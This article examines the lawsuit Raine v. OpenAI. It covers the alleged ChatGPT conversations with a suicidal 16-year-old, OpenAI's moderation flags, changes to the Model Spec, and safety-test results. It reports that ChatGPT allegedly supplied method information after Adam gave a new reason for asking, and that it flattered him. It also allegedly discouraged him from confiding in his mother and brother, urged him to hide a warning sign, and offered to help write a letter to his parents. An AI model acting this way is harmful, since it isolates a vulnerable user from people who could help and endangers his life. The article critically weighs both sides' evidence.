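# Adam Raine's death and his ChatGPT conversations as alleged in Raine v. OpenAI

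## Adam Raine, GPT-4o and the lawsuit

Adam Raine was a 16-year-old high school student in California who died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He began using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in September 2024, first for schoolwork and later to talk about his state of mind. On 26 August 2025 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thinking over several months, and that his death was a predictable result of how OpenAI had designed the chatbot. OpenAI denies responsibility, and no court appears to have ruled on whether the conversations contributed to his death.

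Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988 to reach a trained counsellor. Texting HOME to 741741 reaches the Crisis Text Line in the United States and Canada. Readers elsewhere can call their local emergency number or a national helpline.

Adam's parents say they learned what was in his ChatGPT conversations only when they searched his phone after his death. Only Adam and ChatGPT took part in the conversations, so the stored text is the main evidence of what each wrote.

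### How ChatGPT worked with GPT-4o

During the conversations at issue, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024 and removed from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026), a report on a later lawsuit. GPT-4o is a large language model, a program that assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next in a text, adds one of the likelier ones and repeats the process until the reply is complete. GPT-4o could also take images as input.

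The model bases each reply on the user's latest message, general instructions from OpenAI that the user does not normally see, and as much of the conversation so far as fits within a length limit. That conversation includes the model's own earlier replies. The tone and assumptions of early messages therefore carry forward into later ones, and the same question can produce a different reply after a hundred messages than at the start of a new conversation.

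A language model keeps no record of a user between conversations unless the company adds a way to store one. OpenAI did this with Memory, a ChatGPT feature that stores details about a user and adds them to the input of later conversations. Memory was on by default. It might help a student by storing which courses he was taking, and it could also carry a remark about loneliness into a conversation weeks later.

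In *Complaint* (2025), drafted by their law firm Edelson PC, the Raines list Memory among the features they allege OpenAI built to make users psychologically dependent. The others are human-like mannerisms, sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree with the user), a push to keep conversations going over many turns, and availability at every hour. The existence of these features does not prove that OpenAI intended them to create dependence.

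OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that sets out how its models should behave, including when a user talks about suicide. OpenAI presents it as guidance for the people who train and evaluate its models. ChatGPT does not execute the document like program code, and training makes a behaviour more likely without guaranteeing it, so a particular reply can depart from the Model Spec. For the same reason, a change in the document does not by itself show that the model's behaviour changed on the same day.

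OpenAI also ran a moderation classifier, a model separate from the one that writes replies. It estimates how likely a message or image is to contain a type of harmful content, such as self-harm, and the system flags messages that score above a set level. The score can be high for a harmless message, such as a question for a school essay, and low for a message whose meaning depends on something the user wrote the day before.

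OpenAI has to decide whether a flag ends the conversation, sends it to a human reviewer or is simply recorded. A crisis referral is a reply that directs the user to a hotline, emergency help or a trusted person. The user sees the referral but not the flag, which stays in OpenAI's own systems, and a message can lead to either one without the other. Much of the Raines' case concerns the gap between detecting a risk and acting on it, since they allege that OpenAI's systems tracked their son's decline and never stopped it.

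### What the complaint is

A complaint opens a civil lawsuit. In it, the plaintiffs set out the facts as they see them, name the legal claims they think those facts support, and ask the court for a remedy. Their lawyers choose which evidence to quote and how to interpret it. The defendant responds later in an answer, which OpenAI filed on 25 November 2025. A judge or jury weighs both sides' evidence only if the case reaches that stage.

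In the first lines of the complaint, Adam's parents allege matters about themselves "upon personal knowledge" and everything else "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for statements that a party has reason to think true but did not witness. Nearly everything in the complaint about OpenAI's motives and internal decisions falls under the second phrase. The quoted messages are more reliable because OpenAI can check them against its own records, but the lawyers chose which ones to include. They describe thousands of chats over a few months and reproduce a small part of them. The claim by the Raines' lawyers, Edelson PC, that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" is their interpretation of those messages.

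The Raines sue three OpenAI companies. By their account, OpenAI, Inc. is the nonprofit parent that publishes the Model Spec, OpenAI OpCo, LLC develops and sells ChatGPT, and OpenAI Holdings, LLC owns the underlying technology. They also sue Altman personally, alleging that he directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies and hurried the launch of GPT-4o. The other defendants are up to ten employees and ten investors, sued as "John Doe" so that the Raines can add real names once they learn them. They accuse the employees of helping to bypass safety testing and the investors of pressing for an early release.

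The seven claims are strict product liability for a design defect and for failure to warn, negligence in design and in failing to warn, violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, wrongful death, and a survival action, which carries forward claims that Adam could have brought himself. The parents ask for damages and an injunction requiring OpenAI to adopt safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users. On the day they filed, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

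### The August and October versions

The Raines amended their complaint in October 2025, no later than 23 October, when the press reported the new allegations. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* keeps the same defendants, seven claims and demand for a jury trial, and its opening account of Adam's conversations is almost word for word the same. The list of lawyers no longer includes the Tech Justice Law Project, a legal organisation that had worked on the August version with Edelson PC.

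The main addition is an allegation that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards to keep users engaged. The Raines allege that on 8 May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI stopped requiring ChatGPT to refuse outright to answer questions about self-harm and instructed it to stay in the conversation instead. They allege that on 12 February 2025, two months before Adam died, OpenAI weakened the standard again by taking suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content.

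The August complaint already accused OpenAI of acting on purpose. It alleged that Altman deliberately bypassed safety protocols to release GPT-4o sooner, and that executives knew the product's emotional features would endanger minors. It also alleged that OpenAI's instruction for ChatGPT to assume users had good intentions overrode a safeguard for suicidal users. The October version adds the claim that OpenAI loosened its rules on self-harm twice, once just before GPT-4o launched and once while Adam was using it. It keeps the sentence about who publishes the Model Spec but cuts the August description of the document as "designed to prevent the very harm that killed Adam Raine". That description would have been hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI had used the Model Spec to lower its standards.

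The Raines also connect the February change to Adam's own use of ChatGPT. They allege that it rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, with a tenfold increase in messages containing self-harm language. Even if accurate, these figures don't establish that the change caused the increase, because they don't show whether it began before or after 12 February. A teenager in growing distress might also have written more often regardless of the Model Spec. To support the causal claim, the Raines would need daily figures and evidence of how the revised Model Spec affected the model Adam used.

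### Coordination with other lawsuits

On 6 November 2025, seven more plaintiffs or families sued OpenAI in California over deaths or psychological harm that they attribute to ChatGPT. Their lawyers, who included the Tech Justice Law Project, petitioned on 14 November to have one judge manage these suits and the Raines' suit. They argued that all eight cases involved GPT-4o and the same main defendants, and that separate proceedings would mean questioning the same witnesses repeatedly. They expected to need testimony from at least 20 OpenAI staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses.

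OpenAI supported the petition. Matthew Raine and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another suit, opposed it. Judge Stephen M. Murphy heard the matter on 30 January 2026 and granted the petition on 3 February in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). By then the group had grown to twelve cases. He recommended San Francisco as the site and paused all twelve until a coordination trial judge took over. During the pause, the parties could not file discovery motions, which ask the court to settle disputes over the exchange of evidence, or proceed with challenges to the complaints. They still had to negotiate in good faith over pending evidence requests.

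Coordination means that one judge handles the pretrial work the cases share. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* says the aim is to streamline that work and address common questions about whether GPT-4o is a defective product. Each suit keeps its own plaintiffs and facts, and the cases do not have to be tried together. The judge did not endorse any family's account by grouping the cases, and allegations about another person's conversations are not evidence of what happened in Adam's.

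The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces the petition with the warning that it is "a partisan presentation". The lawyers who wrote the petition also made plain errors. In one passage they date the Raines' filing to August 2026, and they give two different ages for a man who died. They summarise Adam's case with a stock phrase about "AI-related delusional disorder" that they use for most of the other plaintiffs too. The Raines' own lawyers open both versions of their complaint by alleging emotional dependence and encouragement of suicidal thoughts, and they mention no such disorder there.

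The group of coordinated suits has continued to grow, reaching nineteen according to the Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*, an undated announcement by one of the firms involved. A settlement that made news in January 2026 came from separate litigation involving Google and Character.AI, a company whose users talk with invented characters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026). OpenAI was not part of that settlement.

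*Raine v. OpenAI* is pending as one of the coordinated cases in San Francisco, where families were still pursuing their claims against OpenAI on 1 December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026). No trial date or settlement in the Raines' case appears to be public.

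## September 2024 to April 2025: the conversations as the complaint describes them

In the amended complaint, Edelson PC portrays Adam as a hardworking student during his first months with ChatGPT. From September 2024 he asked about geometry, chemical formulas, the Hundred Years' War and when to use Spanish verb forms. He asked how hard it was to get into top universities, what each was known for and what the weather was like on campus. He also asked whether a biochemistry degree could lead to medicine, whether neuroscience was the same as psychology, and whether a background in forensics could help him join the FBI. In October he used ChatGPT to work through California's driving laws, including the restrictions on new drivers.

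By November Adam was also discussing music and Japanese comics with ChatGPT. Besides his distress, he talked to it about politics, philosophy, girls and family drama, and sent it photographs from books he was reading, according to The New York Times' *A Teen Was Suicidal. ChatGPT Was the Friend He Confided In* (2025). The Raines allege that ChatGPT praised his curiosity from the start and drew him in with offers to continue. Their lawyers quote many of his questions from these early months but none of ChatGPT's answers, so for this period the allegation rests on the lawyers' description.

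The chronology also leaves out much of what was happening in Adam's life. His parents told The New York Times that a long-standing health problem flared up that autumn and he switched to an online programme to finish the school year at home. Online schooling left him more isolated, regardless of any part ChatGPT played. He began keeping late hours. He still went to the gym with his older brother almost every night, his grades improved, and his mother said he was looking forward to going back to school.

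### Late autumn: numbness, bereavement and the first disclosure

In late autumn Adam asked ChatGPT why he felt lonely, bored and anxious, but neither happy nor sad. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings. He then wrote that his dog and his grandmother had died recently and that he felt nothing. ChatGPT described numbness after a loss as one way the brain protects itself, and offered to keep talking or to help him think of ways to remember them.

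He also asked which philosophy matched his view that life has no meaning. ChatGPT named absurdism and existential nihilism, added that people can still choose how to live, and asked what still mattered to him. Adam answered that he lived for his family. He said he loved them, thought they were good people and wanted to see how their lives unfolded.

The Raines object that ChatGPT kept the conversation going and never suggested that Adam talk to a mental health professional. The New York Times describes the replies from this period as words of empathy, support and hope. Both descriptions fit the exchanges in the chronology. In those exchanges, Adam had not yet mentioned suicide, so there was no obvious reason for a crisis referral, though ChatGPT could reasonably have suggested that he tell a parent or doctor how he felt. In the complaint's opening pages, the lawyers quote a much more approving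 reply to a similar remark about meaninglessness, but they do not date it or include it in the chronology.

Adam told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts in December. He wrote that his anxiety got very bad, that he never acted on intrusive thoughts, and that thinking of suicide as a possibility could feel calming. ChatGPT replied that this was hard to share, that he was not alone, and that such thoughts were common among people with anxiety. The Raines argue that his message should have triggered every safety protocol OpenAI had.

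The quoted reply contains no crisis referral. It begins with "First", which suggests that more followed, so the excerpt alone can't establish that ChatGPT never offered one. ChatGPT could offer sympathy but could not send anyone to see Adam. A referral could have put him in touch with a person able to act. Crisis centre workers learn to recognise when someone needs an intervention or a welfare check, Shelby Rowe of the Suicide Prevention Resource Center told The New York Times.

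### January to early April 2025: warnings alongside continued conversation

The Raines allege that from January 2025 ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods when he asked for it, sometimes with crisis referrals that their lawyers call perfunctory. They say that in one March exchange ChatGPT at first resisted and provided crisis resources, then answered after Adam gave a different reason for asking. They allege that ChatGPT had suggested that reason.

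Matthew Raine told The New York Times that he repeatedly saw messages from ChatGPT encouraging his son to contact a helpline. The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* reports that The Washington Post counted 74 warnings against suicide in account data shared by the family's lawyers. But Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit focused on children's online safety, told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that naming a hotline does not interrupt a harmful exchange if the conversation continues (Tuquero, 2025).

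On 10 March Adam asked whether ChatGPT would consider him suicidal. He wrote that he often thought about killing himself, but that fear of the afterlife and "a little hope" held him back. ChatGPT identified this as suicidal ideation. After he said he had come close to acting more than once, it called his thoughts "active" suicidal ideation and told him, "that part of you that hesitates is worth listening to".

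The Raines' lawyers present this exchange as an example of ChatGPT offering "guidance and encouragement" for suicidal behaviour, but the words they quote do not fit that description well. The reply identified the risk accurately and supported Adam's reasons for staying alive. Its weakness was that the quoted part did not direct him to anyone else. The lawyers mark a break in the middle of the exchange, so the missing text may have included a referral.

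In several of the next messages, which are undated, Adam wrote that he was going to end his life that night. The Raines acknowledge that ChatGPT answered each one with a gentle suggestion to reach out for help, but they object that it then carried on as before. Someone who says he will attempt suicide within hours needs emergency help immediately. The Raines' lawyers do not quote these replies, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT urged him to call someone at once or only mentioned the option.

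According to the complaint, between 22 March and 4 April Adam told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts. After the first, he wrote that ChatGPT was the only one who knew about his attempts. ChatGPT thanked him for his trust and said it was heartbreaking to be the only one who knew. The quoted part of the reply did not urge him to tell anyone else. Maria Raine told The New York Times she was devastated that there had been no alert system to warn her that her son's life was in danger.

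Some of ChatGPT's replies after the later attempts were more direct. On 27 March it twice described what Adam had done as extremely dangerous and possibly fatal. The Raines accept that it suggested medical attention but say it took no other meaningful action. On 4 April it gave him first-aid advice. They allege that when he played down the danger, it moved on to his depression instead of insisting on emergency help. When he later asked whether he should get medical attention, it suggested that he should.

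These replies count against any claim that ChatGPT failed to recognise the danger or never advised him to seek care. They also support a narrower criticism, that it let him decide how urgent the situation was. A teenager who has just harmed himself may have strong reasons to play it down, and his reassurance is a poor guide to the danger he is in. Bradley Stein, a child psychiatrist who has studied how chatbots evaluate responses to suicidal thoughts, told The New York Times that they can help young people work through problems, but he thought them very poor at recognising when to "pass this along to someone with more expertise".

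### The replies about his family

The New York Times reports that ChatGPT repeatedly recommended that Adam tell someone how he felt, but at key moments deterred him from seeking help. The Raines' lawyers focus on those moments and allege that ChatGPT systematically isolated him from his mother and other people. They quote only a handful of exchanges to support this, and OpenAI says the excerpts need more context.

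One exchange concerned Adam's older brother. The Raines' lawyers do not date it and say only that Adam had said he was close to nobody except ChatGPT and his brother. Tuquero, who saw portions of the transcripts that the family provided, dates it to a Saturday in March and reports more of his message. Adam called ChatGPT his only friend, then added that perhaps his brother was one too. But he wrote that "my brother isn't friends with me, he's friends with what I show him", and that ChatGPT knew more about him.

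ChatGPT replied that Adam's brother might love him, but claimed he had met only the side of Adam that Adam let him see. It said that it, by contrast, knew his darkest thoughts and fears and was still listening as his friend. A crisis referral would have directed Adam toward other people. He had just named someone he might talk to, a brother he saw almost every night at the gym, and the obvious suggestion was to confide in him.

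In the fuller message, Adam himself raised the idea that his brother knew only part of him, and ChatGPT repeated it with approval. This weakens any suggestion that the chatbot invented the distance between the brothers, but it fits the Raines' allegation of sycophancy rather well, since the reply presented a lonely teenager's doubt about his brother as close to fact. The reply ran to 384 words, by Tuquero's count, and the lawyers quote about 40 of them. Some of the rest might have encouraged Adam to talk to his brother.

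On 24 March, after the second reported attempt, Adam asked ChatGPT whether anyone would notice what had happened. It allegedly advised him on how to avoid attention. He then told it that he had tried to get his mother to notice without saying anything, and that she had not remarked on it. ChatGPT sympathised with his disappointment and contrasted her silence with its own attention to him. It treated her silence as evidence that she could not see his pain, when she may have missed a sign that he never explained. Referring him to help would have meant urging him to tell her in words, or to tell someone else that day.

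Three days later, the Raines' lawyers say, Adam described to ChatGPT a difficult discussion with his mother about his mental health. He had told it about a third suicide attempt a few hours earlier. The lawyers do not quote his description. ChatGPT replied that for now it was okay, and "honestly wise", to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain.

The words "for now" left room for a later conversation, but Adam had reported an attempt that same day and could not safely wait for one. If his talk with his mother had gone badly, a crisis referral could have directed him to a counsellor by phone or text, another relative or a doctor instead, along with urgent medical care. His mother, Maria Raine, is herself a social worker and therapist. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI's filing claims Adam told ChatGPT that people he trusted ignored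 his cries for help. If he did write that, it would be a reason to help him find someone who would listen.

A few minutes later Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his intent in his room, so that someone would find it and try to stop him. He was telling ChatGPT that he wanted help and did not know how to ask for it aloud. In a crisis referral, ChatGPT would have urged him to ask for that help directly: to wake or call someone at once, tell them he was in danger and stay with them, or to contact 988 if he could not face telling his family.

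ChatGPT allegedly asked him not to leave the sign where others would see it, and suggested making their conversation the first place where someone truly saw him. It then offered to help him think about who might be safest to talk to in real life, if he ever wanted to, or to keep the matter between the two of them.

The Raines' lawyers summarise this as ChatGPT urging Adam to keep his suicidal thoughts secret from his family. That is slightly too strong, because the end of the reply mentions the possibility of telling somebody. The lawyers also cut some text between the request to hide the sign and the proposal that followed. The missing words could affect the tone, but they seem unlikely to change the main problem, which is that Adam had said he wanted someone to stop him, and ChatGPT discouraged the one step he had proposed and left any other for later.

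Matthew Raine discussed this exchange in his written testimony to a United States Senate subcommittee (Raine, 2025, in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*). By his account, Adam had hoped that one of his parents would find the sign, though the word in the quoted message is "someone". Raine also told the senators that he and his wife had no idea their son was suicidal and had thought of ChatGPT as a study tool. Nobody can know whether a relative would have found the sign and learned of the danger while Adam was still alive.

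### The last week

On 6 April, two days after the fourth reported attempt, Adam described how he imagined his death. ChatGPT allegedly responded with approval when the message called for alarm. The next day he called his suicide inevitable, but also wrote that he would like to go to the first day of school and see whether anything changed. The Raines allege that ChatGPT endorsed this plan and so made suicide seem reasonable. His message still showed some doubt, as his March message about hope had. ChatGPT could have responded better by asking what he wanted to be different and who could help him change it before school started.

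He also told ChatGPT that he didn't want his parents to think they had done something wrong. In the same message he wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, which OpenAI later cited in its defence. ChatGPT replied that his parents would carry the loss for the rest of their lives, but did not give this as a reason for him to seek help. It offered to help him write them a letter saying they were not to blame. The New York Times reports that Adam left no note.

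The amended complaint gives two dates for the offer. Paragraph 8 places it five days before Adam's death, which would be 6 April, and paragraph 66 places it in the early hours of 10 April, the day before he died. The August version contains the same mistake. The Raines' lawyers, Edelson PC, may have confused the exchange with the conversation of 6 April. Tuquero's account fits the later date. The full transcript should settle the point, but it is under seal.

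In a crisis referral, his worry about what his death would do to his parents would have been a reason to contact them that night. They were at home, and he could have told them what he had told ChatGPT, with a counsellor's help if he needed it. ChatGPT's offer of a letter addressed the same worry, but his parents would have read his explanation only after his death.

In the last conversation, on 11 April, Adam showed ChatGPT his preparations. ChatGPT allegedly recognised what he intended, answered his questions and continued the conversation. He died hours later.

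His parents believe he would still be alive without ChatGPT. Jonathan Singer, a suicide prevention expert at Loyola University Chicago, told The New York Times that people may think about ending their lives for many reasons and that "it's rarely one thing".

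## What OpenAI's systems flagged and why the conversations continued

The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation classifier scored Adam's messages for signs of self-harm throughout these months. In *First Amended Complaint, Raine v. OpenAI*, their lawyers report that it flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of which scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. They say the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

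By subtraction, 196 of the 377 messages scored 50% or lower, so the threshold for a flag was fairly low. A low threshold flags more messages from people in danger, but also more harmless ones. The lawyers do not say how many of the flagged messages came from Adam and how many from ChatGPT.

The total also suggests that the rise was less steady than the two weekly rates imply. At three a week, December would account for about 13 flags, leaving about 360 for the fourteen weeks from January to 11 April, or about 25 a week. A week-by-week count would show how long OpenAI had to act. It had longer than the lawyers' dates suggest if flags were already that frequent in January or February, and less time if most of them came in a few very bad weeks in March.

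The Raines allege that Adam's use of ChatGPT grew over the same period, from under an hour a day in December to an average of 3.7 hours a day by March, often past two in the morning. They say that 67% of his conversations touched on mental health but don't explain how anyone classified them. Their message counts vary. They give more than 300 chats a day by April in one passage, more than 300 messages sent "in a single day" in another, and more than 650 messages a day exchanged between Adam and GPT-4o in a third. The last two are compatible, since ChatGPT normally answers each message once, but 300 may have been a peak rather than his daily habit.

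### Live records or a later test

The complaint says that OpenAI's systems documented Adam's decline "in real-time" and that the figures it cites come from what those systems recorded. But the only source it names for the scores is the Moderation API, a tool OpenAI offers to outside developers for checking text and images. Anyone with a copy of the conversations, including the family, could run them through it. The complaint cites no internal log or witness for the scores. It also says that analyzing whole conversations, which OpenAI could have done, "would have revealed" warning signs.

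The flags therefore seem more likely to come from a later run by the family's side than from live records, though the wording allows either. If they were live, OpenAI had hundreds of warnings about Adam's account while he was alive. If they came later, they show that an OpenAI tool could detect the risk, but the Raines would still have to prove that ChatGPT used the same classifier with the same threshold at the time. Checking OpenAI's own logs could settle this.

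The Raines also cite OpenAI documentation for the claim that the tool detects self-harm content with "up to 99.8% accuracy". Accuracy is a weak measure of how well a system detects something rare. If one message in a thousand concerned self-harm, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

OpenAI's classifier scored the last image Adam uploaded at 0% for self-harm, although GPT-4o allegedly recognised what he intended. The classifier may have scored the image without the surrounding messages. The score supports the Raines' claim that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, but it weakens their claim that the system had "every capability needed" to identify him as a high-risk user.

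### The count of mentions of suicide

The Raines' lawyers count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, and stress that the chatbot mentioned it six times as often. The count does not show who raised the subject, and a mention in a helpline's name counts the same as one in a harmful answer.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* includes a sample reply to a user who says he might kill himself. The user's message doesn't contain the word "suicide", but the reply uses it twice, both times in naming a hotline, so a chatbot that followed this example would use the word more often than the user.

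Crisis referrals, however, probably explain only a small part of ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions of suicide. The Washington Post counted 74 warnings, which would account for about 150 mentions if each used the word twice. The length of ChatGPT's replies may explain more. They tend to be much longer than the messages that prompt them, and the one about Adam's brother ran to 384 words. If its replies were on average six times as long as Adam's messages, he and ChatGPT would have used the word at the same rate. A more useful count would sort ChatGPT's mentions into referrals, refusals, general discussion and answers that helped Adam plan.

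### How a conversation continues after a flag

OpenAI outlined its safeguards in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a statement published on the day the Raines sued. Some details may have been different in April, but a message can pass through such a system as follows:

1. The user sends a message, and the classifier scores it and may flag it.
2. GPT-4o writes a reply. Its training should make it respond with sympathy and a crisis referral even without a flag.
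3. A classifier checks the reply. If it identifies a breach of the model's safety training, the system blocks the reply. OpenAI admits that classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious the content is, and then the reply goes through.
4. The user reads the reply and can write again. Unless OpenAI has set a rule that a flag, or a certain number of flags, locks the conversation or alerts a person, the process starts over.

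OpenAI said in the statement that its human reviewers handled users who planned to harm other people. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It mentioned no equivalent review for users at risk of suicide, so a flag on Adam's account could have gone unread by a human.

The Raines argue that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations because ChatGPT already refuses requests for copyrighted books and some images. They say it will "stop the conversation" in such cases, but in their own example, ChatGPT declined to make an image for Adam and invited him to ask for something else. The comparison does show that OpenAI could make ChatGPT refuse a particular request, and refusing to give information about suicide methods would have been more important.

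Ending the whole conversation is a harder choice, because a teenager who has just told someone for the first time that he wants to die may feel rejected and not reach out again. ChatGPT could have refused the dangerous request, urged Adam to contact a person, and kept talking with him while he did so. OpenAI could also have alerted a trained reviewer without ending the conversation.

### False alarms and repeated flags

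Intervening is difficult at OpenAI's scale because even a small error rate produces many false alarms. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users, and OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of them, or 1.2 million people a week, showed indicators of suicide or self-harm, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. If a classifier identified all of them but also wrongly flagged 0.2% of everyone else, a rate invented for illustration, it would flag about 2.8 million people, of whom about 1.6 million would be false alarms.

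If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each flagged user, OpenAI would need more than 11,000 full-time reviewers. Calling the police or a parent after every flag would also expose many users who were in no danger, so a single flag is a poor reason for such a drastic step.

Adam's account was allegedly flagged 377 times over several months. In the same illustration, if errors in one week were unrelated to errors in the next, only about 3,200 of the wrongly flagged users would be flagged again a week later. Real errors are less independent, since a novelist working on a book about suicide might trigger the classifier every week. Even so, 377 flags are much stronger evidence than one, especially for a user whose Memory entries allegedly recorded that he was 16 and called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". OpenAI could have ranked accounts by the number and severity of their flags and had a small team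 review the highest-ranked ones first.

OpenAI has since acknowledged, in *Our commitment to community safety*, that a pattern across messages can reveal a risk that no single message does. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published thirteen months after Adam's death, announced updates meant to recognise risk as it emerges over time. These updates do not prove that the same tools were ready in early 2025. But counting flags on an account is simple, and if the flags existed then, the scale of ChatGPT does not explain why nobody looked at Adam's account.

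### OpenAI's rules in 2022, 2024 and 2025

The Raines also allege that the conversations continued because OpenAI had instructed ChatGPT to continue them. They say changes in May 2024 and February 2025 undid a July 2022 rule that had barred any discussion of suicide. The published texts support only part of this account.

| Version | What ChatGPT should refuse | How it should treat a user in distress |
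|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | No instruction in the passage the Raines reproduce |
| May 2024 | Encouraging or enabling self-harm | Listen, encourage the user to seek support, give crisis resources when applicable, and do not change or quit the conversation |
| February 2025 | Encouraging or enabling self-harm | Much the same, in more detail; "never" change or quit the conversation; always advise immediate help if danger is imminent |

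Under the 2022 guidelines, ChatGPT was supposed to decline "inappropriate content", as Fortune (2023) reported when the guidelines became public. This included self-harm content, defined as "content that promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". A request for information about methods would probably fall under that definition, but a boy who writes that he feels numb, or that thinking about suicide calms him, is not asking for such content. The Raines' lawyers nevertheless describe the rule as a ban on "any discussion of suicide or self-harm". The best argument for their reading is that "depicts" is broad, and that the guidelines exempt education and wellness from the rule on sexual content but not from the rule on self-harm.

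It is also doubtful that flat refusals lasted until May 2024. OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language. OpenAI has an interest in that account, but if it is accurate, the change came more than a year before GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) likewise describes the new document as based partly on guidance already in use.

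OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) made the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm a rule, which neither users nor developers could override. The instruction not to "change or quit the conversation" was a default, which ranked below a rule, and the next sentence referred back to the ban. The ban appears before that instruction in the document, although the Raines' lawyers write that it came "only after" it. OpenAI also described the text as a first draft that it had "not yet used" in that form, so it is hard to argue that publishing it on 8 May reprogrammed a model launched five days later.

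The February 2025 revision left self-harm out of the section on disallowed content, as the Raines allege, and put it in a section on taking extra care in risky situations. The Raines' lawyers emphasise a milder instruction there, to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm". The same section also says that ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm", a rule with the highest level of authority. It includes a sample question about suicide methods, which ChatGPT should decline to answer while offering sympathy and a helpline. The instruction never to quit the conversation has a lower level of authority.

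The sample replies also show that OpenAI expected ChatGPT to follow both instructions by staying in the conversation without giving the information requested. In one reply marked as a violation, the assistant says it is uncomfortable with the topic and changes the subject. In the approved reply to the question about methods, it refuses to give the information, urges the user to contact someone and offers to listen.

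The Raines call the combination an "unresolvable contradiction", which overstates the problem. They argue more persuasively that, in practice, a chatbot that always continues gives a persistent user many chances to obtain a harmful answer, and that the instructions on distress set no point at which ChatGPT should hand the conversation to a person. They also say the Model Spec barred ChatGPT from asking users what they intended, so it could not tell whether a request was about suicide. That restriction appears in the February 2025 version, under illicit behaviour. Under the May 2024 version, ChatGPT was supposed to ask clarifying questions when a request was markedly unclear.

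The amended complaint is inconsistent about refusal. Paragraph 105 says the Model Spec "commanded ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests and provide crisis resources". Paragraph 121 says it eliminated the rule that ChatGPT must refuse any discussion of self-harm. Both could be true if OpenAI allowed ChatGPT to discuss self-harm but not to answer dangerous requests, and the published texts say roughly that. But this reading weakens the accusation that OpenAI removed its central protection. It suggests many of the replies the Raines quote broke OpenAI's rules, including the February instruction to avoid "normalizing harmful behavior". OpenAI would still have to explain why its training and classifiers did not prevent those replies.

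The Raines want OpenAI to restore the rule they say it abandoned. They also cite a September 2025 open letter from clinicians, which recommends that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by saying it is not human and directing the user to a trusted person or 988. The refusal suggested in the 2022 guidelines, "I can't answer that", does not direct a suicidal teenager to any help.

### Whether safeguards weakened in long conversations

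OpenAI gave a different explanation on the day of the lawsuit, saying that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, then give an answer that broke its rules many messages later. In the statement, OpenAI didn't discuss Adam's conversations or say when it had discovered the problem.

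The Raines treat this as an admission that OpenAI had concealed a dangerous flaw. As evidence, they cite OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports safety tests of GPT-4o's successor. They say GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when tested with single prompts, and 73.5% in multi-turn conversations. They describe these scores as success rates for "identifying" such requests, but the tests measured how often another language model, acting as grader, judged that the reply contained no unsafe output. A score of 73.5% would mean that GPT-4o failed in about a quarter of the test cases.

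That is a serious failure rate, but the drop from 100% reflects more than conversation length. OpenAI explains that the newer test uses many rounds of messages and is also deliberately harder, because models had scored nearly perfectly on the old one. To isolate the effect of length, OpenAI would have to give the same model the same requests at the start of a conversation and again after a hundred messages. OpenAI also tested the latest version of GPT-4o available in August 2025, which may have differed from the one Adam used.

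The Raines infer that OpenAI tested GPT-4o almost entirely with isolated prompts before launch. The system card makes this plausible because it presents the multi-turn test as new, but it doesn't rule out other tests in 2024. The claim that OpenAI admitted the weakness only after the lawsuit is less convincing, because OpenAI published the system card on 7 August, nineteen days before the Raines sued. But few parents would have found a warning in a table of test scores, and the statement of 26 August was much plainer.

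Later results suggest that the problem was not confined to GPT-4o. In an October 2025 update, OpenAI reported that GPT-5's score on self-harm instructions in this kind of test had risen from 80.5% in August to 89%. It cautioned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.4 describes newer tests in which a simulated user holds an extended conversation about self-harm. These are closer to Adam's situation, where a reply could seem acceptable by itself but add to the danger because of the messages before it.

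The Raines accept that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, but they reject this as the main explanation and call OpenAI's emphasis on it a "distraction" from the company's decision to change the rules. They allege that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning, "not even in a first exchange". If so, conversation length cannot explain those replies, although Memory could have carried details from earlier conversations into a new one.

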